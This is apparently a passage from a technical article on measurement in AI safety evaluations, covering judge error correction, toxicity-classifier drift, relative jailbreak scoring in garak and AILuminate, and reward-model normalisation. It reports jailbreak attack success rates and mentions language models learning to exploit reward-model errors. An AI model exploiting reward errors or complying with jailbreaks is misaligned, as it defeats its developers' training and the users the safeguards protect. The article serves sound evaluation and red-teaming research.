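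A test by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how far this can go. Judges marked answers to test questions as right or wrong, which involves the same formula with accuracy in place of harm. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
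|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting the models' scores with shared error rates made the error worse, and the resulting interval still lay entirely on the side favouring the wrong model. Estimating error rates separately for each model fixed that problem, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

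Fiedler recommends calculating TPR − FPR for each model and reusing error rates only if the values are close. This check isn't sufficient, because C and D would pass it with a TPR − FPR of 0.60 each, even though their TPRs differ by 0.14, as do their FPRs. Comparing the two rates separately is safer. Even small differences matter when the models are nearly tied. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in TPR − FPR, yet the shared correction with the same judge put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

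### How many labels does the correction need?

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so any sampling error grows as that difference shrinks. In the mathematics of Lee and colleagues, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n is the number of answers that only the judge scores, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people label. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. The table below assumes that α is 0.5, that n is very large, and that people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from the model.

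| Judge | TPR − FPR | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 | 0.90 | ±3 points |
| TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16 (model C) | 0.60 | ±9 points |
| TPR 0.60, FPR 0.40 | 0.20 | ±34 points |
| No judge, 200 random answers labelled by people | – | ±7 points |

For model C, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and report the share of harmful answers in a random sample of 200. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than people alone. A judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers must be right more than about 85% of the time, and more often still when α is far from 0.5. None of the seven judges they compared on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of response quality.

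A judge's TPR is harder to estimate when harmful answers are rare. Wan and colleagues labelled 520 Llama-3 answers but found only 26 harmful ones, of which the classifier caught 10. Its measured TPR was 38%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 57%. Labelling only the answers that the judge flags would take less work, but it wouldn't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

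PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference, works better with weak judges. It starts from the human result on a random sample of the model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose people find that 55% of a sample of C's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 49% of the sample but 46% of all C's answers. The sample seems slightly more harmful than the rest, so PPI++ subtracts part of the 3-point difference, here about 60%, from 55% and estimates α at 53%. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, and with a useless judge the result is the human estimate.

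This method needs a labelled sample from every model, and Lee and colleagues show that such methods become biased if the share of successes in the sample differs from that in the full set. In Fiedler's biology test, the method correctly found that Gemma was ahead but overestimated its lead. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when TPR − FPR is low, instead of searching for the method with the most favourable result.

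### When the judge changes over time

A judge can also score models unevenly if it changes between scoring one model and another. The best-documented case is the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and many researchers have used it on language models' outputs. Jigsaw retrained the model behind it repeatedly, often without telling users.

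In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to models to complete. The number of openings that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 when the set's creators scored them, by September 2020, to 11,676 in February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% drop, though these counts give 46%.

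Scores for models' outputs fell too. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among 25 completions of an opening, averaged across openings. GPT-3's had been 0.75 on toxic openings. Pozzobon (2023), in a summary published under the same title, reports that it was 0.62 when the API scored the same completions again. A developer who scored a new model then and compared the result with GPT-3's published score would have seen an improvement of 0.13 even if the new model had written exactly the same text.

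This affected the public ranking on HELM, a benchmark that kept the toxicity scores from the time it added each language model. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old and had tested 37 models, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic.

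### Why rescoring is better than normalising each year

Suppose models from 2020 had an average toxicity of 0.50 under the old version of a judge, and models from 2023 have an average of 0.40 under the new one. If the new version also gives the 2020 outputs an average of 0.40, the models haven't improved. If it gives those outputs 0.48, the models have improved. Normalising each year's scores gives the same result in both cases.

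Normalisation also can't undo a change in the judge that affects some texts differently from others. When the API rescored one opening about arthropods, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while the score of an opening containing an obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. This reversed their order, so no order-preserving rescaling of the old scores could have produced the new ones. Both changes seem to correct mistakes, so rescoring can make the measurements more accurate as well as more consistent.

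Averages can also shift unevenly. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of six systems, most of them designed to reduce toxicity, and applied min-max scaling to each set of results. This removed the general fall in scores, but the expected maximum toxicity of DAPT, which trains a model further on curated text, still fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of four other systems barely changed.

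An evaluator should rescore everything that depends on the judge's scores. RealToxicityPrompts also uses Perspective scores to sort its openings into toxic and non-toxic groups. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the completions and kept the old groups, models looked less toxic than when they rescored the openings too. This is probably because the old toxic group included many openings that the newer version of Perspective scores as non-toxic, and these lead to milder completions.

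Rescoring is possible only if someone has kept the outputs, so Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish them with the date of scoring. For rankings that keep adding models, they recommend rescoring a fixed control set of texts each time, and rescoring every earlier model's outputs if the control scores have changed. Rescoring ensures that the same version of the judge scores every model, but that version may still make more mistakes on some models than on others. Correcting for this still requires human labels for each model.

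Researchers will soon be unable to rescore texts with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 61 papers that had used Perspective to evaluate language models. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but recommend using them only for historical comparisons.

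From January 2027, anyone comparing a new model with one from those papers will have to score both models' outputs with a different classifier. Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, which researchers can keep and run again. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service could cause the same problem as Perspective, because the model behind its "latest" label may change.

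## How does scoring models relative to each other or to a baseline change safety rankings?

A relative safety score depends partly on the other models or the baseline in the comparison, so it can change while the model's answers stay the same. If an evaluator averages relative scores over several tests, adding one model can reverse the order of two others. Scaling scores between fixed limits avoids this, but someone has to choose the limits.

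### How the choice of models changes a score

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent twelve language models 400 plain harmful requests each, then the same requests wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. On the wrapped requests, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 9.4% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to 70.8% for Alibaba's tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had an ASR of 17.4%.

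Suppose an evaluator uses min-max scaling to turn these rates into safety scores, so that the lowest ASR gets 100 and the highest gets 0. Llama-3.1-70B then scores

100 × (70.8 − 17.4) / (70.8 − 9.4) = 87.

If the evaluator tests only the six large models of the twelve, Mixtral-8x7B has the highest ASR, at 41.0%, and Llama's score drops to 75. If Mixtral is also left out, Llama has the highest ASR of the remaining five and scores 0. Other relative scores also change with the set of models tested. In the table, a positive z-score means safer than average, and the last column is the share of the other models that had a higher ASR than Llama.

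| Models in the comparison | Llama's ASR | Min-max score | z-score | Other models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 17.4% | 87 | +0.83 | 64% |
| The six large models | 17.4% | 75 | +0.02 | 20% |
| The large models without Mixtral | 17.4% | 0 | −1.71 | 0% |

The five ASRs in the last row are within 8 percentage points of each other, but min-max scaling stretches this range over the whole scale from 0 to 100, which makes the 0 look alarming. With 400 requests, Llama's ASR has a margin of error of about 4 points.

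Removing a model doesn't change the order of the others on a single test, but it can when an evaluator averages scores from several tests. The next table averages two min-max scores, one for plain requests and one for wrapped requests, for each of three of Pal's small models, then repeats the calculation with a fourth model.

| Model | ASR, plain | ASR, wrapped | Average score, three models | Average score, four models |
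|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 54 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 50 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 50 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | – | 100 |

Llama-3.2-1B leads Qwen when three models are compared, but falls far behind it when the fourth is added. The fourth model has a much lower ASR on wrapped requests than the other three, which widens the range of scores on that test from 5.6 to 17.0 points. Llama's 5.2-point lead over Qwen on wrapped requests therefore shrinks from 93% of the scale to 31%. The range on plain requests, where Qwen leads, hardly widens, so Qwen's lead there counts for almost as much as before.

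### garak's z-scores

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is a free tool that tries to make a language model fail, for example by leaking data or obeying a jailbreak. A probe sends the prompts and a detector labels the answers. For each pair of probe and detector, garak calculates the pass rate, which is 1 − ASR. It then converts the pass rate to a z-score relative to the pass rates of a "bag" of other models.

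garak's *Calibration* describes a score above +1 as much better than average and a score below −1 as much worse. The middle 10% of models, between −0.125 and +0.125, get the label "competitive". These descriptions assume that pass rates roughly follow a normal distribution, and garak runs a statistical test of how well they do.

Suppose the bag's pass rate on one probe averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that passes 55% of the tests gets a z-score of +1.5, even though it fails 45% of them. On a second probe, the bag averages 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the same model passes 84%. Its z-score there is −1.5, but it fails only 16% of the tests. A developer who looked only at the z-scores would work on the second weakness first, although the model fails tests on the first probe almost three times as often. The garak documentation warns that a great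 z-score can go with a low absolute score, and the reverse.

The bag needs regular updates because older models are easier to beat. If a new bag averages 60% on the first probe, with the same standard deviation, the z-score of the model that passed 55% drops from +1.5 to −0.5. garak's developers acknowledge that frequent updates make runs hard to compare. They look for recent models of several sizes, mostly with open weights and no more than two from any provider. The file bag.md in the source code lists the current models and the configuration used to test them. Two z-scores can be compared directly only if both came from the same bag. Otherwise, they need to be recalculated from the pass rates.

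*When Scanners Lie* (2026) points out that a scanner's ASR depends on the evaluator that labels the answers. A new detector can therefore move a z-score unless garak also rescores the bag.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, grades models by the share of their responses that violate its rules on harmful content. It divides this share by that of a reference system:

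S* = model's violation rate / reference's violation rate.

A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", is absolute, and it requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. A model with a violation rate of 1.2% could therefore get any of the other four grades:

| Reference's violation rate | Ratio | Grade |
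|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 1.0% | 1.2 | Good |
| 0.5% | 2.4 | Fair |
| 0.3% | 4.0 | Poor |

*AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, explains how MLCommons chooses the reference. MLCommons takes the two safest "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores. At least two accessible systems therefore always get "Good" or better, even if the safest of them were to give violating answers to 10% of prompts.

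Using the second-best system as the reference, instead of the best, makes a real difference to the grades. MLCommons' results page for version 1.0, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists Google's Gemma 2 9B as "Very Good", so its violation rate must have been at most half of the reference's. Gemma is also an accessible system. If MLCommons had used it as the reference, the actual reference system would have had a ratio of at least 2 and a grade of "Fair" or worse.

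The ratio also becomes unstable as the reference gets safer. AILuminate grades each type of hazard separately, and the official test has 1,000 prompts per type in each language. If the reference gives three violating responses and a model gives four, the ratio is 1.3 and the model gets "Good". If the reference had given only one, the same model would get "Poor".

*AILuminate* identifies errors by the automated judges as the largest source of uncertainty. Scoring the reference with the same judges cancels an error only if it multiplies both scores by the same factor. False alarms add violations to both scores, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The error rates of MLCommons' jailbreak judges turn true violation rates of 10% and 20% into measured rates of 42.5% and 47.0%. At those error rates, a model with twice the reference's true rate would have a measured ratio of 1.1 and receive a "Good"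 instead of a "Fair".

MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time and raise the standard, so a model that stays the same can lose its grade. To prevent confusion, MLCommons ties every official score to a release version. Anyone who publishes a score must give that version and label results from retired versions as obsolete. Readers can then see that a "Good" from one version shouldn't be compared with a "Good" from another, but they can't tell whether an old model would keep its grade unless someone tests it on the new version.

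*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses the same grade bands with a different reference. It raises the limit for accessible systems to 31 billion parameters. Only three such systems were tested, and the reference is the one that ranked second on plain requests. The benchmark uses this reference to grade models both with and without attacks, so a model's two grades are comparable.

### Change in points, ratios or log-odds

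Evaluators often compare each model with its own baseline, to see how much an attack or an update has changed it. The result depends on how they measure the change. Here are three of Pal's models:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain requests | 16.8% | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| ASR, wrapped requests | 65.2% | 70.8% | 12.6% |
| Change in percentage points | 48.4 | 59.0 | 10.8 |
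| Ratio | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Change in log-odds | 2.23 | 2.90 | 2.06 |
| Highest possible ratio | 6.0 | 8.5 | 55.6 |

The small Qwen model worsened more than the large one in points and log-odds, but less as a ratio. Ranking all twelve models by ratio would make Gemma-2-2B the least affected by jailbreaks, although it complied with almost two thirds of the wrapped requests. Its ratio is low because its baseline was the worst of the twelve. Even if Gemma had complied with every wrapped request, its ratio would have been lower than Qwen2.5-72B's. Pal rejects ratios for this reason.

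Ratios are also imprecise when the baseline is small. An ASR of 1.8% is about seven successes in 400 requests. Two more baseline successes would have reduced the large Qwen model's ratio from 7.0 to about 5.6, below the small model's ratio.

A ratio can also change when an evaluator counts safe answers instead of harmful ones. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues scored models' harmlessness from 0 to 1, before and after adding jailbreak strings to the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.981 to 0.879 and GPT-4o mini from 0.849 to 0.765. They lost almost the same percentage of their original scores, 10.4% and 9.9%. But Claude's distance from a perfect score grew more than sixfold, from 0.019 to 0.121, while GPT-4o mini's grew by about half, from 0.151 to 0.235.

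Changes in log-odds have the same size whichever outcome the evaluator counts, and they have no ceiling. Across Pal's twelve models, the change in points ranged from 7.6 to 59.0, while the change in log-odds ranged from 1.7 to 2.9. Wrapping the requests therefore seems to have had a fairly similar effect on every model, and most of the variation in points came from the models' different starting rates. The small models' average shift was 0.33 larger, but this gap fell to 0.03 when Pal assumed that the judge missed 10% of successes and wrongly flagged 1% of other answers.

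The right measure depends on the purpose. An operator who expects 1,000 wrapped requests wants to know how many more of them a model would comply with than if they were plain, which is about 590 for the small Qwen model and about 108 for the large one. The change in percentage points gives this directly. The change in log-odds is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an attack works equally well on strong and weak models. Pal recommends reporting the ASR under attack next to the baseline, and adding the change in log-odds when models differ in strength. Readers can calculate any of the three measures from the two rates, but they can't recover the rates from a single measure of change.

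Log-odds and percentage points can also rank the same changes differently. MLCommons reports the change under attack in percentage points and calls it the Resilience Gap. In its jailbreak benchmark, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 8.85% to 20.45% for non-violent crimes and from 5.21% to 14.78% for child sexual exploitation. The increase for non-violent crimes is larger in points (11.6 against 9.6), but the increase for child sexual exploitation is larger as a ratio (2.8 against 2.3) and in log-odds (1.15 against 0.97).

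An average change also depends on which models are tested. The average Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cautions against reading this as a large improvement, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed. Three of the five large models in the new test had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. The three accessible models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average.

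### Ratios to a base model, capped at 1

Developers who modify a model often want to know what the change damaged. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a flaw, to test tools that look inside models. They wanted these models to resemble the original in every other way, so for general knowledge and chat quality they divided each modified model's score by the original's and capped the result at 1. In one published collection, chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original's.

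The cap suits this purpose because it stops an improvement on one test from making up for damage on another. Suppose a modified model has ratios of 1.3 on one test and 0.7 on another. The plain average is 1.0, the same as for an unmodified model, while the capped average is 0.85.

Capping relative safety scores at 1 can hide large differences in safety. If the base model passes 60% of safety tests, a variant that passes 60% and one that passes 90% both score 1. Another developer's variant might also pass 90% but score only 0.95 because its base model passed 95%. A capped ratio shows whether a variant has become less safe than its own base model, but it can't rank variants of different base models by safety or identify the best of several improvements.

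Capping also turns random variation into apparent damage. If an unchanged variant scores 5% above the original in half of its test runs and 5% below it in the other half, the average ratio is 1.0 without a cap and 0.975 with one. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging the runs before applying the cap.

### Fixed limits instead of other models

With fixed bounds, like those of the Open LLM Leaderboard, other models can't affect a model's score. If 0 meant an ASR of 100% and 100 meant an ASR of 0%, Llama-3.1-70B would score 82.6 in all three comparisons above.

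Some measures have no natural upper limit, so an evaluator has to choose one. Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SecLens*, rated twelve models on finding security flaws in software, using measures that included cost. Their cap for cost is $0.50 per task, and the score is

1 − min(cost / 0.50, 1).

With a fixed cap of $0.50 per task, a model that costs $0.10 scores 0.80, whichever other models are in the test. But the cap hides the difference between models that cost $0.50 and $5, since both score 0. If prices fell until every model cost less than $0.05, all of them would score above 0.90 and cost would barely affect the ranking. The evaluator would then need a new cap and a new version number.

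The ends of the scale can also be reference scores from particular models, if those scores stay fixed. Adding a model to the comparison then doesn't change the other models' scores, but changing either reference changes every score, as a new AILuminate reference does.

HELM, the Stanford benchmark whose toxicity ranking Pozzobon and colleagues rescored, moved away from relative scores. It originally ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3 would get as much credit on Pal's wrapped requests for beating Qwen2.5-72B by 0.6 points as for beating Qwen2.5-0.5B by 58.8 points.

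Developers can also manipulate a win rate by entering extra models. Suppose model A beats model B on one test and B beats A on another, so both have a mean win rate of 50%. B's developer can take the lead without improving B by entering a slightly worse version of it, which loses to B on both tests and beats A only on the second. B then beats half of its rivals on the first test and all of them on the second, so its mean win rate rises to 75% while A's stays at 50%.

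For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom and colleagues instead put the results of five safety benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The extra version of B would not affect this average. The tests still don't count equally, because one that separates models by 0.50 affects the ranking far more than one that separates them by 0.05. A common scale also doesn't make the tests equivalent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points this out about its own comparison of ten models, which combines results from different testing methods.

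### What relative scores are good for

Relative scores help people choose between the models available now. A company picking a chatbot this month needs to know which candidates are safer, and a raw violation rate of 1.2% means little to a buyer who doesn't know what is normal. Relative scores also help a developer tell a weak model from a hard test. If a model fails 45% of the tests on a probe where the bag fails 60%, the whole field has a problem. If it fails 16% where the bag fails 2%, the cause is probably specific to that model, and other developers may already know how to fix it.

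Relative scores can't establish that a model is safe enough to use. MLCommons wants AILuminate's overall grade to help non-specialists decide whether to release or buy a system, and in its guide to version 1.1 it describes "Good" as both a competitive level of safety and the minimum acceptable one. Comparison with the reference can show that a system is competitive, but setting a minimum acceptable level requires a separate judgement about how much harm is tolerable. MLCommons cautions on the results page that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

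Reporting the raw rate next to the relative result solves much of this problem. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer Reflection reports that its model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models with the best trade-off between that rate and helpfulness. The ranking could change as soon as a competitor releases a safer model, but the rate would still be accurate, and a buyer could see from it that about one harmful request in nine got through.

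An evaluator can also set an absolute limit that no comparison can override. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026), a system that takes unsafe actions in 20% or more of cases gets the lowest safety band and a warning that it is unsuitable for deployment. AILuminate has an absolute limit only at the top of its scale. If it also had one at the bottom, a model could not get a "Good" just because the reference was almost as dangerous.

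## Can reward model scores be compared after normalisation?

Evaluators can compare two reward models' scores after normalising them, but only if the normalisation removes an arbitrary constant that each model may add to all its scores for a prompt. Applying a single z-score or min-max formula to the whole dataset doesn't remove this constant. Normalisations that do remove it also remove any sign that all the responses to a prompt are good or bad. Some also remove information about how strongly a reward model separates the responses, which affects how quickly a language model learns from that reward model.

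### Why every prompt has its own zero point

Training under the Bradley–Terry model constrains only the difference between two rewards, and in the usual training data both responses answer the same prompt x. Adding a number C(x) to every reward for that prompt therefore changes no prediction:

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The number can be different for each prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point.

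Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, explain why this is a problem for reward ensembles. In an ensemble, several reward models score each response, and their scores are combined, for example by taking the mean, median or minimum. Developers use ensembles because a language model trained on a single reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Taking the minimum should guard against this, since a response gets a high score only if every reward model gives it one.

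Suppose reward models V and W each score a good and a bad answer to two prompts. W gets the order wrong on the first prompt, and V gets it wrong on the second. "W shifted" is W with 10 subtracted from its rewards on the first prompt and 10 added on the second. It makes the same predictions as W, so it fits the training data equally well.

| Answer | V | W | W shifted | Minimum, V and W | Minimum, V and W shifted | Mean, V and W | Mean, V and W shifted |
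|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, good | 1.0 | −0.5 | −10.5 | −0.5 | −10.5 | 0.25 | −4.75 |
| Prompt 1, bad | −1.0 | 0.5 | −9.5 | −1.0 | −9.5 | −0.25 | −5.25 |
| Prompt 2, good | −0.5 | 1.0 | 11.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Prompt 2, bad | 0.5 | −1.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 4.75 |

On both prompts, the shift changes which answer has the higher minimum of V and W, from the good answer to the bad one. After the shift, the model with the lower zero point on a prompt gives the minimum for both answers, and here that is always the model that is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues also test a rule that subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. With two models, this equals the minimum, so it fails in the same way.

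The mean still ranks the answers correctly within each prompt, because the shift adds the same amount to both scores. But it misranks answers across prompts, since a bad answer to the second now scores 4.75 and a good answer to the first scores −4.75. A chatbot tested mainly on the second prompt would look better than one tested mainly on the first. If two chatbots answer the same prompts equally often, the shifts add the same amount to both averages, so the difference between them doesn't change.

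Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero points during training by adding a small penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. On the first prompt, W's rewards add up to 0 and the shifted version's to −20, so the squared sums are 0 and 400. Both fit the preferences equally well, so training favours W. This makes ensemble members comparable, but it doesn't give zero an absolute meaning, because the penalty pulls a pair's average reward towards zero whether both responses are harmful or both are excellent.

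Another remedy is to collect different data. In chatbot rankings that use the Bradley–Terry model, each chatbot is compared with many others, so only one arbitrary constant remains for the whole ranking. Training data for reward models usually compares each response with just one other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the data should also include comparisons between responses to different prompts. Each of these comparisons provides evidence about the difference between two prompts' zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't arise for reward models trained on labels of individual responses, such as "toxic" or "factually correct".

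### Which normalisations remove the constant?

Z-scoring each model's rewards over the whole dataset doesn't remove C(x), and can introduce ranking errors. Across the four answers, V's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.79 and the shifted W's have one of 10.03, almost all of it due to the constants. Dividing by 10.03 shrinks the shifted W's gap between the two answers to the second prompt from 2 to 0.20, while dividing by 0.79 widens V's gap from 1 to 1.26. The mean of the two z-scores is then 0.23 for the good answer and 0.76 for the bad one, although the mean of the raw rewards ranked them correctly. Min-max scaling over the whole dataset produces the same error.

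Centring the rewards for each prompt removes C(x). The evaluator subtracts a reward model's mean reward for a set of responses to the prompt, and this mean also contains C(x), so the constant cancels. Centring the shifted W gives back W. Both reward models need to score the same set of responses, or their zero points will still differ.

| Normalisation | Removes C(x)? | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|
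| One z-score or min-max formula for the whole dataset | No | The model's overall scale |
| Subtracting the mean for each prompt | Yes | The average level of each prompt |
| The same, then dividing by one standard deviation for the whole model | Yes | The average level of each prompt and the model's overall scale |
| z-scores or min-max scaling within each prompt | Yes | Also how strongly the model separates the responses on each prompt |
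| Percentile ranks within each prompt | Yes | Also the relative distances between responses |

The scale of the rewards is less arbitrary than their zero point. Doubling all the rewards would change the model's predictions, for example from a preference probability of 0.73 to 0.88. But reward models trained on labels from different annotators, or for different lengths of time, can differ in scale. Dividing the centred rewards by a single standard deviation for each model removes that difference and preserves which prompts have large gaps.

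Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt hides this, because with only two answers every z-score is 1 or −1. On the first prompt, V's correct gap of 2 and W's mistaken gap of 1 become the same size, so the two answers tie when their scores are combined.

To compare chatbots, the evaluator also has to centre the scores of all their responses together. Centring each chatbot's scores separately would be a within-model normalisation and would remove the difference between their average scores.

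Rewards scaled within one reward system are still useful for comparisons within that system. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained language models with five reward systems to study how to divide a fixed computing budget. They considered the raw rewards incomparable, so they applied min-max scaling within each reward system and budget level. The scaled rewards can show which division of the budget worked best under each system, but not which system produced the better model. To compare models across systems, Wilhelm and Kao used the accuracy of final answers on two mathematics tests. The best runs averaged between 69.8% and 71.4%, so the systems performed almost equally well.

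### EPIC and STARC

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, have worked on the more general problem of measuring how far a learned reward function is from the intended one. The usual test was to train an agent on the learned function and see how it behaved. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this test is misleading. A user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst outcome.

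Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the two functions directly after removing differences that can't change which behaviour is best. These include a positive change of scale and potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any bounded function of the state, and γ, the discount factor, is the weight given to a reward one step later. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except those for the first and last states. The last state's term vanishes in a long discounted run, leaving −Φ of the starting state, a constant that depends only on where the agent starts, much like C(x).

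EPIC has two steps. The first puts each function R into a standard form that is the same for every shaped version of it:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action and the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. If γ is 0, this reduces to the reward minus the average reward in the same state. With prompts as states and whole responses as actions, that is the same as centring each prompt. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions and converts it to a distance,

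√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

W and the shifted W make identical predictions, but the correlation of their raw rewards is only 0.08. After centring, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. V and W rank the answers in opposite orders on both prompts, so after centring, the correlation between V and the shifted W is −0.80 and the distance is 0.95. Their raw correlation is −0.06, which wrongly suggests that the models are unrelated.

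Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two reward functions limits regret, the reward an agent loses under one function when it behaves optimally for the other. But the limit gets weaker if the situations agents encounter are rare in the sample used to measure the distance. Two reward models that agree on ordinary responses may therefore disagree about the unusual ones that training can produce.

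The choice of sample causes a second problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where they are inaccurate. For language models, centring on plausible responses to each prompt would be safer than centring on random text.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that also starts by putting rewards into a standard form. They standardise because raw values can be far apart even when two reward functions rank all behaviours in the same order, as with a function and 100 times that function. Raw values can also be close together when the rankings are opposite, as with a function with tiny values and its negative.

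Like EPIC, STARC ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. It also ignores changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's expected reward. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order exactly when they differ only in these three ways. To calculate a STARC distance, an evaluator standardises both functions, divides each by a measure of its size, and measures how far apart the results are.

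Skalse and colleagues prove that their STARC distances bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low regret and a large one means high regret is possible. EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by using information about how the particular environment works.

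Both methods ignore the scale of rewards, but scale matters when developers train language models. Training usually maximises the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the original. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so two reward models at a distance of zero can produce quite different language models at the same λ. C(x) has no such effect, because it doesn't favour any response to a prompt over another.

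### When scaling changes the test cases

Min-max scaling within one reward model can't reverse any of its pairwise preferences, but it can affect an evaluation that uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows both points.

They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with ten reward models, and min-max scaled each model's scores across the whole dataset. For every two reward models, they chose the ten pairs of responses on which the models differed most, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better. This took 450 judgements instead of the 10,000 needed to compare every pair of responses to the same prompt.

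Scaling affects which pairs reach the judge. Luo and colleagues measure disagreement as the absolute difference between the two models' scaled gaps. Suppose V's and W's scores both have a range of 10, and consider two pairs of responses:

| | V's gap | W's gap | Disagreement, V's range 10 | Disagreement, V's range 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Second pair | 1 | −3 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

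The first pair ranks higher. But if V gives one other response in the dataset an extremely low score, V's range stretches to 40 and the second pair ranks higher. Large differences in C(x) between prompts can also stretch the range, even though C(x) cancels within each gap.

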